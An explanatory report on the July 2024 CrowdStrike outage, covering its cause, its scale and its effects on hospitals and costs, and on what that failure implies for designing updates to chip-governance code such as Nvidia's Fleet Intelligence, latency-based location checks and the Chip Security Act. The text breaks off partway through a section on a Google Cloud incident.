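# The 2024 CrowdStrike Outage and the Design of Updates to Governance Code on AI Chips

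## Privileged code, and the code proposed for governing AI chips

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software on Windows computers around the world, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Falcon ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so when it failed, the whole computer crashed. Many would not start again until a technician deleted the file by hand.

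People who design controls for AI chips have good reason to study the CrowdStrike outage. Governments, think tanks and one large chip maker are working on code that would report an AI chip's location, check what it runs, or stop it when a permit lapses. (AI chips, also called accelerators, are chips for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units, or GPUs, in data centres.) This code would run on very large numbers of nearly identical machines, and its makers would update it centrally, as CrowdStrike updated Falcon. But CrowdStrike's customers wanted Falcon to work, whereas the holder of a smuggled chip wants the controlling code to fail. A precaution that would have helped a hospital in 2024, such as an easy way to switch the software off, would also help the smuggler.

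### Privilege, signatures and proof at a distance

A modern processor runs code at different levels of privilege. In *user mode*, a program can reach only its own memory and must go through the operating system for everything else, such as a file or a network connection. In *kernel mode*, code can read and write any memory and control any device. If a web browser, which runs in user mode, makes a fatal error, it closes and the rest of the computer keeps running. If kernel-mode code makes the same error, the operating system's own memory may be corrupted, so Windows halts the machine and shows the blue error screen that travellers saw at airports in July 2024.

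A *driver* is software that an operating system uses to control a particular device. For example, the software someone installs for a graphics card so that a game will run is a driver, and part of it runs in kernel mode. Security products such as Falcon control no device, but they also load as drivers because they can watch every program on the machine from the kernel. On an AI server, the operating system cannot use the accelerators without the GPU driver.

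*Firmware* is software that runs inside the device itself. A home router has firmware, for example, and a faulty update from the manufacturer can leave the router unusable. An accelerator's firmware starts the chip, manages its power and memory, and answers requests from the driver. Programs on the server cannot override it. A rule in firmware therefore applies even to an operator who has full control of the server, as long as the operator cannot replace the firmware with another version.

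*Digital signatures* prevent the swap. A manufacturer computes a signature from the file and a private key that it alone holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since. A phone makes this check before it installs an update to a banking app. The check doesn't show whether the file works properly. CrowdStrike itself issued the file that crashed its customers' machines, so a signature check would have let it through.

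*Secure boot* repeats the signature check each time a device starts. A small program, fixed in the chip at manufacture, checks the signature on the next piece of code and runs that code only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on until the system is running. A games console that starts only its manufacturer's system software works this way.

*Remote attestation* lets a distant verifier confirm the result. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, combines it with the random number (so that nobody can replay an old answer) and signs the combination with a private key inside the silicon. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of known good versions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think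 tank, lists related uses already in service: many multiplayer games rely on the Trusted Platform Module, a security device in the player's computer, to keep cheats out, and Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

### Can the code stop the chip?

*Governance code* means privileged code or firmware that applies a rule, set by a government, a treaty or the manufacturer, about the use of a chip. Proposals differ in purpose and technique, but the distinction that matters most for outages is whether the code can stop the chip. *Reporting code* only collects and sends information, such as the chip's location, while *enforcing code* can slow or halt the chip. A fault in reporting code ordinarily loses some data, but a fault in enforcing code, or in the licences and lists it relies on, can take working accelerators out of service in many places at once.

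Falcon could crash computers because it ran in the kernel, even though CrowdStrike did not design it to shut them down. Code that only reports can also stop a machine if it runs in the kernel or in firmware, which is an argument for keeping it out of both wherever its job allows.

### Reporting code: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The most widely deployed example is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional way for data-centre owners to find failing parts and idle capacity. A program on the server, called the agent, sends readings to a cloud service. According to Nvidia's documentation (2026), the agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and error events. It also reads the server's processor, memory, disk and network use, and monitors the drivers, Nvidia's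 CUDA software layer, the network links between servers and the software containers on the machine. The Italian site TecnoAndroid, in *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), describes the agent as open source and read-only, so it changes nothing on the GPU.

Nvidia backs these readings with remote attestation, which compares evidence from the GPU with reference values for genuine components. But Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide limits attestation to the Blackwell generation and newer. Hopper chips, the older generation that includes the much-smuggled H100, can run the agent without attestation. For those chips, Nvidia relies on reports from server software that the operator controls.

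How the tool establishes location is less certain. Nvidia has confirmed to Reuters that it can show which country a chip is in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions server telemetry and communications latency, but TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not specified the method it will use in audits. The latency method itself is well understood. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explained it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from 2025. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal and starts a clock, and the chip answers with its authenticated identity. Since no signal outruns light, the time to the answer puts a ceiling on the distance:

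distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer has declared a chip to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there receives the chip's answer after a round trip of 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is within 750 kilometres, or within about 500 if the signal travelled by optical fibre, which carries light at roughly two-thirds of that speed. Shenzhen is some 2,500 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds. The test cannot tell Kuala Lumpur from Singapore, which is also within range, but this precision is often sufficient for export enforcement.

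An operator can delay an answer but cannot hurry it, so a fast answer shows that the chip is near, while a slow one shows very little. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, presents critics' objection that operators can fool such checks with proxies, private networks or artificial delays. The objection is weaker against a check that accepts only fast, signed answers. A proxy next to the landmark does not hold the chip's private key, so it must forward the question to the real chip, which adds a delay that the check measures. The proxy can avoid this only if somebody has extracted the key. CSIS makes a stronger point that a missing signal is poor evidence of smuggling, because many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips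 at once. Any such system must therefore tolerate chips that do not answer for innocent reasons.

The cost looks modest. CSIS estimates under $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the optional tool, Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that certain cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing, known as neoclouds, must now use it to verify which chips they have and where. The verification serves audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but that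 figure does not separate the chips of foreign neoclouds from those of customers who installed the software for maintenance. Nvidia gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid, and has disclosed no penalties for non-compliance, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

Nvidia writes new versions of the agent, but the customer's administrator installs them, using the account with full control of the server. The same account can remove the agent, which would leave Nvidia unable to monitor those GPUs, though they would keep computing. A bad release could also stop Nvidia from monitoring part of its fleet, but this would be a mild failure compared with the July 2024 outage, and an operator who had not yet installed the release would notice nothing.

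### Enforcing code: the CNAS security module

In January 2024, CNAS set out an early design for code that enforces rules on AI chips. It centres on a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date, and that the chip has a current operating licence if the rules require one. If any check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

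The licence would be a key for a single chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator would renew it at intervals. CNAS compared it with the product keys that unlock commercial software. It had in mind owners who acquired a chip in breach of an export agreement and users who refuse a legally required verification. Firmware that passed the module's checks could also, for example, enforce limits on what the chip may compute, or attest to the size of a training run so that a developer could prove compliance with a reporting threshold without revealing the data.

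CNAS saw an advantage in delivering new export rules to chips as software updates. It also wanted the module to force users to install corrected firmware if someone found a security hole. In the outage of 19 July 2024, computers that missed the faulty file kept working, but under the CNAS design a chip that misses an update stops. An operator who suspected that a new release was defective could not safely wait to see how it behaved on other people's machines, unless the module allowed some delay.

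When CNAS wrote, AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia were already selling chips with many of the necessary features. Those chips lacked protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access to them, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add it. In the meantime, it proposed proceeding in stages: firmware updates carrying an early form of the licence for exports to places with a high risk of diversion, then chips on which tampering leaves visible traces, then chips that resist tampering outright. Regulators would rely on the mechanisms in friendly settings before hostile ones, and researchers who found weaknesses would receive prizes. These stages protect against attackers, but protecting against the manufacturer's own mistakes requires sending each update to a few chips before sending it to all.

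### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have so far concentrated on reporting. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House from Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others, to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that traced Nvidia chips worth $1 billion to China in three months. The original bill would have required location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of further mechanisms. The Senate version directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of covered chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* singled out that phrase because such methods could give attackers a way to disable the chips.

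The bill has since become more cautious. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who claims no legal experience, compared it with the 2025 text and found that the main deadline had moved from 180 days to a year. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expected the committee's version to cost BIS about $12 million up to 2031, to pay for about ten extra staff.

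Press accounts often call the bill a location-tracking mandate. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the defence bill on 28 June is looser than that. Within a year of enactment Commerce must require exported data-centre AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Four kinds of mechanism qualify:

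- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic attestations, meaning here a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, with no cryptography involved;
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

Commerce could thus satisfy the law without putting any code on a chip. Rehman points out that the first option, periodic inspections, gives a smuggler time to move the evidence because the inspections need not be unannounced. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site that drew on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the ping is the hardest option to evade, and one research centre estimated in September 2026 that it is also the cheapest.

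The June text does not require anyone to install a mechanism that stops a chip. Under a rule of construction, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording does not ban Commerce from requiring them, and after a study due within two years Commerce may require "enhanced" mechanisms. But the powers the text lists are to verify ownership and location, keep records and demand information. None is a power to disable chips, and Infobae reads the bill the same way.

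Huizenga's text also does not direct Commerce to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, so the ping option would probably reach chips as a software or firmware update. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the final rule may require companies to report the failure to BIS after a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. The March version made this reporting mandatory. The chip would keep running after a failed check. The June text leaves Commerce to decide in its rules how manufacturers should test and release updates.

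The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend.

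*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised texts of several chip bills for the annual defence act during November. On 4 December, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the Chip Security Act needed to enter the final package. Her sources spoke of minimal changes, and she described a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the choice of methods in the June text. At that point negotiators had not released the package and Congress had not passed it, but enactment was likely because Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

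Foster wants to go further, and Infobae reports that he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operators of advanced chips to hold licences and each chip to verify its licence before connecting. That would move American law from code that reports to code that enforces rules, close to what CNAS sketched. His party will control the House from January, so the bill may get a hearing. The announcement leaves open who would issue the licences, how often a chip would check, and whether an unlicensed chip would stop computing or only stay off a network.

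| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a chip by design? | Who can update it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | In use; Nvidia has announced a requirement for some foreign neoclouds | No | Nvidia publishes versions; the customer's administrator installs them |
| Ping-based checks under the Chip Security Act | Cleared for the final defence bill; not yet law | No | Unsettled; Commerce would write the rules, and firmware would normally need the manufacturer's signature |
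| CNAS security module | Proposal from January 2024 | Yes | The manufacturer; the operator cannot decline |
| Foster's operating licences | Bill announced for 2027 | Probably | Not specified |

For code in firmware, a "no" in the third column applies only to the current version. A manufacturer that can update a chip's firmware to answer location pings can also update it to check a licence, as CNAS proposed for exported chips. Foreign buyers have drawn this conclusion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could reveal its location or allow someone to disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor, but that does not rule out a later firmware update adding one.

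## How one configuration file crashed 8.5 million Windows machines

Like a chip maker that controls its chips' firmware, CrowdStrike could change what its software did on customers' machines long after they had installed it. It released new versions of the Falcon *sensor*, the program that runs on each protected computer, and between versions it sent out files of detection rules. CrowdStrike tried each new version on its own staff's machines first and then on early adopters' machines, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The rule files went to all customers at once, and customers could not delay them.

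The file that crashed computers on 19 July 2024 contained detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August, is the fullest account of the failure. It traces the crash to a mismatch between a new kind of rule, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied data for only 20.

### How the sensor applies a rule

Falcon looks for behaviour that suggests an attack. Windows notifies Falcon's kernel driver, csagent.sys, of certain events, such as a program creating a file, and the driver can block a program that looks malicious. CrowdStrike's drivers load early in start-up so that Falcon can watch for malware that starts before ordinary programs.

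In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse *named pipes*, which are channels through which two programs exchange data, on one computer or across a network. Gergely's *The biggest-ever global outage* gives the example of one program sending files to another. Attackers can also use named pipes, for instance to pass commands to a program planted on the machine, so CrowdStrike wanted rules to separate suspicious pipes from ordinary ones.

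The company built these rules from the following parts:

- A *Template Type* is a blank form for one kind of rule, with a fixed set of fields. CrowdStrike compiles it into the sensor as code, so it changes only when the sensor does.
- A *Template Instance* is one completed form, and therefore one detection rule. CrowdStrike's engineers write it without touching the sensor's code.
- A *Channel File* carries a bundle of Template Instances to customers' machines. Channel File 291 carried the rules on named pipes and similar channels.
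- The *Content Validator* checks a Channel File in CrowdStrike's own systems before release.
- The *Content Interpreter*, part of the sensor, reads the Channel File on the customer's machine and compares events there with the rules.

Suppose, for illustration, that the form had one field for the pipe's name and another for the program that created it. If an attack used a pipe with an unusual name, an engineer could put that name in the first field and a *wildcard*, a pattern that matches any text, in the second. The rule would then flag any program that created a pipe with that name.

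Channel File 291 had a name ending in ".sys", like a driver's, but it contained no executable code. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), the sensor downloads channel files only over a connection secured with the company's own certificate, compares each file's fingerprint with the one CrowdStrike supplies, and repeats the comparison before loading the file from disk. Like a signature, these checks confirm only that a file is genuine, so the faulty file passed.

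### Twenty inputs for 21 fields

CrowdStrike recorded the number of fields in each Template Type in a definitions file, which listed 21 for the named-pipe type. But the sensor code that gathered data about each new pipe and passed it to the Content Interpreter supplied only 20 values.

The definitions file also determined which fields engineers could fill in when they wrote rules, and the Content Validator checked finished rules against the same file. An engineer could therefore fill in field 21, and the Validator would approve the result. No step compared the file's count of 21 fields with the number of inputs the sensor's code supplied.

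The mismatch did no harm as long as field 21 held a wildcard. A simplified version of the Interpreter's work shows why:

```
inputs = 20 values that describe the new pipe

for field in 1 to 21:
    pattern = rule[field]
    if pattern is "*":
        continue                  # matches anything: no need to read the value
    value = inputs[field]         # for field 21, no such value exists
    compare value with pattern
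```

If a rule has a wildcard in field 21, the loop skips that field because any value would match. If it has a specific pattern there, the Interpreter has to fetch value 21 to compare it, but the list ends at 20. Some programming languages check the length of a list automatically and would report an error. CrowdStrike wrote the sensor in C++, which makes no such check on an ordinary array unless the programmer adds one. The program therefore reads whatever is in memory where value 21 would be, which is called an *out-of-bounds read*.

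### From February to July

Sensor version 7.11, which contained the mismatch, was in use for 142 days before the crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the dates:

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases sensor 7.11, with the new Template Type for named pipes |
| 5 March | The Template Type passes a stress test, and CrowdStrike sends the first rule to customers |
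| 8–24 April | Three more rules follow and work as intended |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases two more rules, one with a specific pattern in field 21 |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty version |

Before July, no test or release had triggered the faulty code path. During development, CrowdStrike chose 12 fixed cases for automated testing, and every rule in them had a wildcard in field 21. The stress test used a rule that matched any possible value, because the test was meant to load the system heavily and reveal side effects. The four rules sent to customers in March and April also had wildcards in field 21.

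CrowdStrike nevertheless treated this record as evidence that the July rules were safe. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike says it released them because of the tests before the first deployment in March, its trust in the Content Validator, and the earlier successful releases. The March tests and the later releases showed only that rules with a wildcard in field 21 worked. The Validator did check the new pattern, but on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

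Outside certification could not have caught the fault either. CrowdStrike submits each Windows sensor release to Microsoft's driver testing programme, and the tests use the Channel Files current at the time. Microsoft certified version 7.11 months before CrowdStrike wrote the July rules.

### Why Windows could not recover

A machine that had received the new file crashed the next time Windows notified the driver of activity on a named pipe, because the Content Interpreter then applied the new rules and tried to fetch the 21st value.

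CrowdStrike published extracts from a *crash dump*, a record of the machine's memory that Windows saves as it halts. The extracts show what the Interpreter found beyond the end of the list. The list started at a memory address ending in f280. Each of its entries was 8 bytes long and held the address of a short description of one input, made up of a length and the location of the text. To reach entry 21, the program skipped the first 20:

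20 × 8 bytes = 160 bytes, or a0 in hexadecimal

f280 + a0 = f320

Reading this location caused no error by itself, because it was ordinary memory that the sensor was using. But the description of the first input began there, and the Interpreter treated its first 8 bytes as an address, ffffd6030000006a. The final digits, 6a, are 106 in decimal and are probably the length of the first input's text. The front half looks like a leftover fragment of a real kernel address.

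Before using the address, the code checked only whether the value was zero, which programmers often use to mark a missing entry. The value was not zero, so the Interpreter tried to read memory at that address. No memory was available there, and Windows halted the machine.

Windows lets kernel code catch some failed reads and carry on. For example, a driver can recover when an ordinary program gives it a bad address, as long as the address is in the program's part of memory. The bad address in July was in the part reserved for the kernel, where a valid driver should never read from a missing page. Windows therefore treats the failure as a sign that the kernel can no longer be relied on. According to the debugger's note on this type of crash, the error "cannot be protected by try-except", the instruction programs use to catch errors. CrowdStrike had designed the Content Interpreter to handle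 errors caused by faulty rules, but this error never reached its handling code.

Many machines kept crashing after a restart because the file was still on their disks. Each time, the driver loaded during start-up, read the file's rules and crashed, until a technician removed the file or the machine managed to download a corrected one.

CrowdStrike had an interest in how customers understood the failure, so an outside check matters. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) describes the same out-of-bounds read in crash reports from customers' machines. Its example crash occurred at the same instruction in csagent.sys as CrowdStrike's, on a machine that had opened Channel File 291. Microsoft did not trace how the file led to the bad address, which would have required further debugging of the driver. The explanation that a mismatch between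 20 and 21 inputs caused the crash therefore comes from CrowdStrike alone, though the published memory extract supports it by showing 20 valid entries and the program trying to read a 21st.

The driver tried to read from an invalid address, although early commentators, including Gergely, described the fault as an attempted write. The difference matters for security because an attacker who can make a driver write to a chosen place in kernel memory may be able to take over the computer. CrowdStrike argues that even an attacker who controlled the value the driver read could not have run code with it, because the Interpreter would only have compared it with a pattern. The company also says that two outside security firms examined the question. The fault still let a data file crash computers, which caused the outage.

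### The six findings

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six gaps and a fix for each. The last column gives the likely effect if CrowdStrike had made only that fix before the outage.

| Gap | CrowdStrike's fix | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of inputs in the code when CrowdStrike built the sensor | A check in the build tools, written on 19 July and in use from 27 July | CrowdStrike finds the miscount before releasing sensor 7.11 |
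| 2. The Content Interpreter did not check that an input existed before reading it | A bounds check, added on 25 July, and a corrected count of 21 inputs; an update for sensors already in use due by 9 August | The faulty file arrives, but the machine keeps running |
| 3. Every test rule had a wildcard in field 21 | Tests with a specific pattern in each field | A test machine crashes during development |
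| 4. The Content Validator assumed 21 inputs | A check against the number the sensor really supplies, due by 19 August | CrowdStrike's own systems reject the July file |
| 5. CrowdStrike did not test each new rule in the Content Interpreter | Such a test for every new rule | A test machine crashes before release |
| 6. New rules did not go out in stages | Staged rollout, with more control for customers | The first group of machines crashes, and the rest may escape |

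The bounds check has the strongest claim to be the single fix that would have prevented the crash. In the simplified code above it takes one more line, placed before the Interpreter fetches the value:

```
    if field > number of inputs: reject the rule
```

With this line, the July rule would have detected nothing, but the computer would have kept running. CrowdStrike also added a test to check that the input list's size matches the number of inputs a rule requires.

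Four of the other fixes would probably have stopped the outage by catching the miscount or the faulty rule before it left CrowdStrike. The build check looks especially easy to add, since CrowdStrike wrote it on the day of the outage. The company also used it to confirm that no other Template Type had the wrong number of inputs. But all four fixes work only if CrowdStrike finds the fault before release, whereas the bounds check works on the customer's machine, after everything else has failed. If a damaged rule had called for field 500, for example, the build check would not have helped, because the definition and the code would still have agreed, but the bounds check would have rejected the rule.

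Correcting the count from 20 to 21 would also have prevented the July crash, and the new rule would then have worked as its writer intended. But the Interpreter would still not have checked whether later rules called for inputs it did not have.

A staged rollout can limit how many machines a faulty update crashes, but it does not prevent every crash. If CrowdStrike had sent the July rules to a small group first and waited, it could have withdrawn them after the first reports, though those first customers would still have had to repair their machines. The benefit depends on the size of the first group and the length of the wait.

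Some sensors could not receive the software fixes immediately, so CrowdStrike also temporarily changed the Content Validator, which runs on its own side, to allow only a wildcard in field 21. This protected the older sensors from another rule like the one in July.

### How many machines crashed

The figure of 8.5 million comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), posted on 20 July, the day after the crash. Microsoft called it a current estimate and said it was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, which implies a total of more than 850 million. The post does not explain how Microsoft arrived at the number.

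The figure of 8.5 million is best read as the right order of magnitude. A week after publishing it, Microsoft explained that only a subset of the affected machines had sent crash reports, because it samples the reports and collects them only from customers who agree to share them. Microsoft must therefore have used other data or scaled up from a sample, and outsiders cannot check the result.

CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for 78 minutes, which gives an average of

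8,500,000 ÷ 78 ≈ 109,000 machines per minute,

or about 1,800 per second. The machines need not have crashed at an even rate. A computer could receive the file only if it was running Windows with sensor 7.11 or later and was online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. At 04:09 it was just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney, so an office laptop in New York was more likely to be switched off and escape. Servers, airport displays and hospital systems that run all night had no such protection. Falcon on Mac and Linux computers did not crash.

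The outage affected a small share of all Windows machines but caused wide disruption, because large organisations use Falcon on computers that many other people depend on. Gergely reports that Alaska's emergency number stopped working, the British channel Sky News could not broadcast, and McDonald's closed some restaurants in Japan after their tills failed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 5,000 flights in three days, around a third of its schedule.

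CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the fleet as a whole had largely recovered within ten days. The figure includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so it is not the share of crashed machines that technicians had repaired.

### What happened in hospitals

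Most accounts of the damage rely on news reports or statements by the affected organisations. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in *JAMA Network Open*, measured disruption at American hospitals from outside, over the internet. The group, at the University of California, San Diego, had data from before, during and after the outage because it already had a system for detecting ransomware attacks on hospitals.

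About every three hours, the researchers contacted each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many answered. They recorded a disruption when the count was at least two standard deviations from the hospital's usual level. About every two and a half hours, they also contacted the end points through which outside software can request patient records. If an end point did not answer, they counted it as down until it did.

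Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34 per cent) showed a disruption immediately after the update. The address scans alone detected 460 of these, the record-system scans alone detected 206, and both detected 93.

On 19 July the researchers logged 128 periods of downtime in record systems, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before and 10.5 a day in the two weeks after. The organisations whose endpoints stopped responding ran 299 hospitals in total. Their median downtime was 5.1 hours, but this figure is approximate because the scans were two and a half hours apart.

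About 58 per cent of the disruptions seen in the address scans ended within six hours, and about 8 per cent lasted more than 48 hours. Tully and colleagues describe these as shares of services, but the counts behind them, 321 and 43, match the percentages only if the total is 553, the number of hospitals that the scans flagged.

To judge what the failures meant for patients, four researchers examined 1,098 affected services by hand, for example by visiting their web pages. They classed 239, or 22 per cent, as directly related to patients, including systems for viewing scans, staff access to health records and fetal monitoring. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The largest group, 631 services, either had nothing to do with care, such as donation pages and test versions of software, or could not be identified.

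In a statement to Becker's Hospital Review for *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, a CrowdStrike spokesperson called the study "junk science". The spokesperson said the researchers had not checked whether the affected systems ran Windows or Falcon, and had ignored an unrelated outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, at about the same time.

Both objections have merit. The study links the disruptions to CrowdStrike by their timing, and nobody at the hospitals confirmed the cause. Parametrix, an insurance company that monitors cloud services, recorded interruptions at 419 technology companies on 18 July, compared with about 300 on an ordinary workday, and attributed the increase to the Azure outage. The jump from 6 to 128 failures is strong evidence that something unusual happened to hospitals' record systems on 19 July, but it does not distinguish the effects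 of the two outages. The address scans alone supplied 460 of the 759 hospitals, but the study does not report how many hospitals crossed the same threshold on ordinary days, when some would have done so by chance.

Other limits could make the true number of affected hospitals larger. The sample covers only organisations that use software from Epic, one supplier of health records. Services behind a firewall are harder to see from outside, and a crashed computer on a ward might not affect any public address. However, a failed public address does not prove that doctors had lost access to records. The study did not measure injuries, deaths or delayed treatment, so its results cover hospital technology but not harm to patients.

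### What the outage cost

Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, also produced the most widely quoted estimate of the financial damage, $5.4 billion. It published the figure in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) on 24 July, five days after the crash. The estimate covers direct losses at the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that these direct losses are lost revenue and increased expenses.

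According to Parametrix, the outage affected about a quarter of these companies. The loss fell very unevenly:

| Sector | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|
| Health care | $1.938 billion |
| Banking | $1.149 billion |
| Airlines (six companies) | about $860 million |
| Manufacturing | $36 million |

Health care and banking together bore 57 per cent of the loss but earned only 20 per cent of the Fortune 500's revenue. Parametrix's average loss of $44 million per company covers only the roughly 125 companies affected, since $5.4 billion spread over all 500 would be about $11 million each. Airlines lost an average of $143 million each.

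Parametrix's full report, *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), says that the company combined its own financial loss model with records of past cloud failures and live monitoring of 6,000 technology companies. The report does not give the model's equations or assumptions, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. Parametrix published the estimate on the fifth day, too early to use companies' accounts, and Delta had still been cancelling flights the day before. Parametrix also had a commercial reason to draw attention to such losses, though that does not show that it exaggerated them.

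The worldwide cost was probably higher than this figure, which excludes smaller businesses, governments, most foreign companies and anyone whose supplier stopped working. Parametrix acknowledges that knock-on effects would raise the total. The estimate includes an airline's loss, for example, but not the wages a stranded passenger lost by missing a day's work.

Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear much of such a loss themselves before their insurance pays and because their policies have low limits. Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analytics firm CyberCube. The three ranges overlap, but they do not confirm the $5.4 billion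 total, because they estimate only what insurers would pay. The total rests on Parametrix's own model of what companies lost.

Later writers have stretched the estimate. The abstract of *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a paper on the identities that software uses to access company systems, gives the loss as "$5.4 to $10 billion" and attributes it to "a single ungoverned automated agent". CrowdStrike's account describes no such agent. Its engineers wrote the rules, and the company released them as part of its regular operations.

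## Configuration data that controls privileged code

The file that crashed 8.5 million computers was *policy data*, a file that tells privileged code what to do but contains no instructions for the processor. For example, a speed camera's software measures each car's speed and decides whether to take a photograph based on a speed limit that it reads from a file. A council can lower the limit from 50 to 30 by changing that number, without changing the software.

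A mistake in the number can do as much harm as a mistake in the software. If somebody types 3 instead of 30, the camera photographs almost every car. If they leave it blank, the software may crash, unless its programmer planned for a blank. In both cases the software is unchanged but does something nobody has seen it do before.

### Did the label matter?

In both of its accounts of the outage, CrowdStrike stressed that the July update was configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages and let customers delay it, but sent the July file to all of them at once because the file was classed as data. If CrowdStrike had classed it as code, the company's own machines would probably have been the first to crash.

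CrowdStrike's account supports only part of this argument. The company says it sent rule updates by the faster route so that it could respond to new threats "at operational speed", without releasing a new version of the sensor. It does not claim that data files needed less care, and it did check them before release, although its validator expected the wrong number of fields.

In its August analysis, CrowdStrike still called the rules configuration data, but said it would now release them in stages, as it did new sensor versions. A company can therefore call a file data and still release it carefully. The harmful decision was to put speed ahead of staging, and the label probably made that decision look safer than it was.

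The July update does not look urgent either. CrowdStrike said it was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and did not mention any attack in progress. Delaying the update a few hours to test it on the company's own machines would probably have harmed customers little.

### A blank field at Google Cloud

Google had a similar failure eleven months later, in software unrelated to Windows. Google Cloud rents out computing power and storage, which customers' programs request as they need them. Before Google serves a request, a program named Service Control checks that the customer has permission and has not used up its quota. Service Control does not run in a kernel, but every request must pass through it, so when it crashes, the services behind it become unreachable.

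Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The new code would run only when a policy required it, and no policy did yet. The staged release therefore did not test the new check, much as CrowdStrike's early rules had never used field 21.

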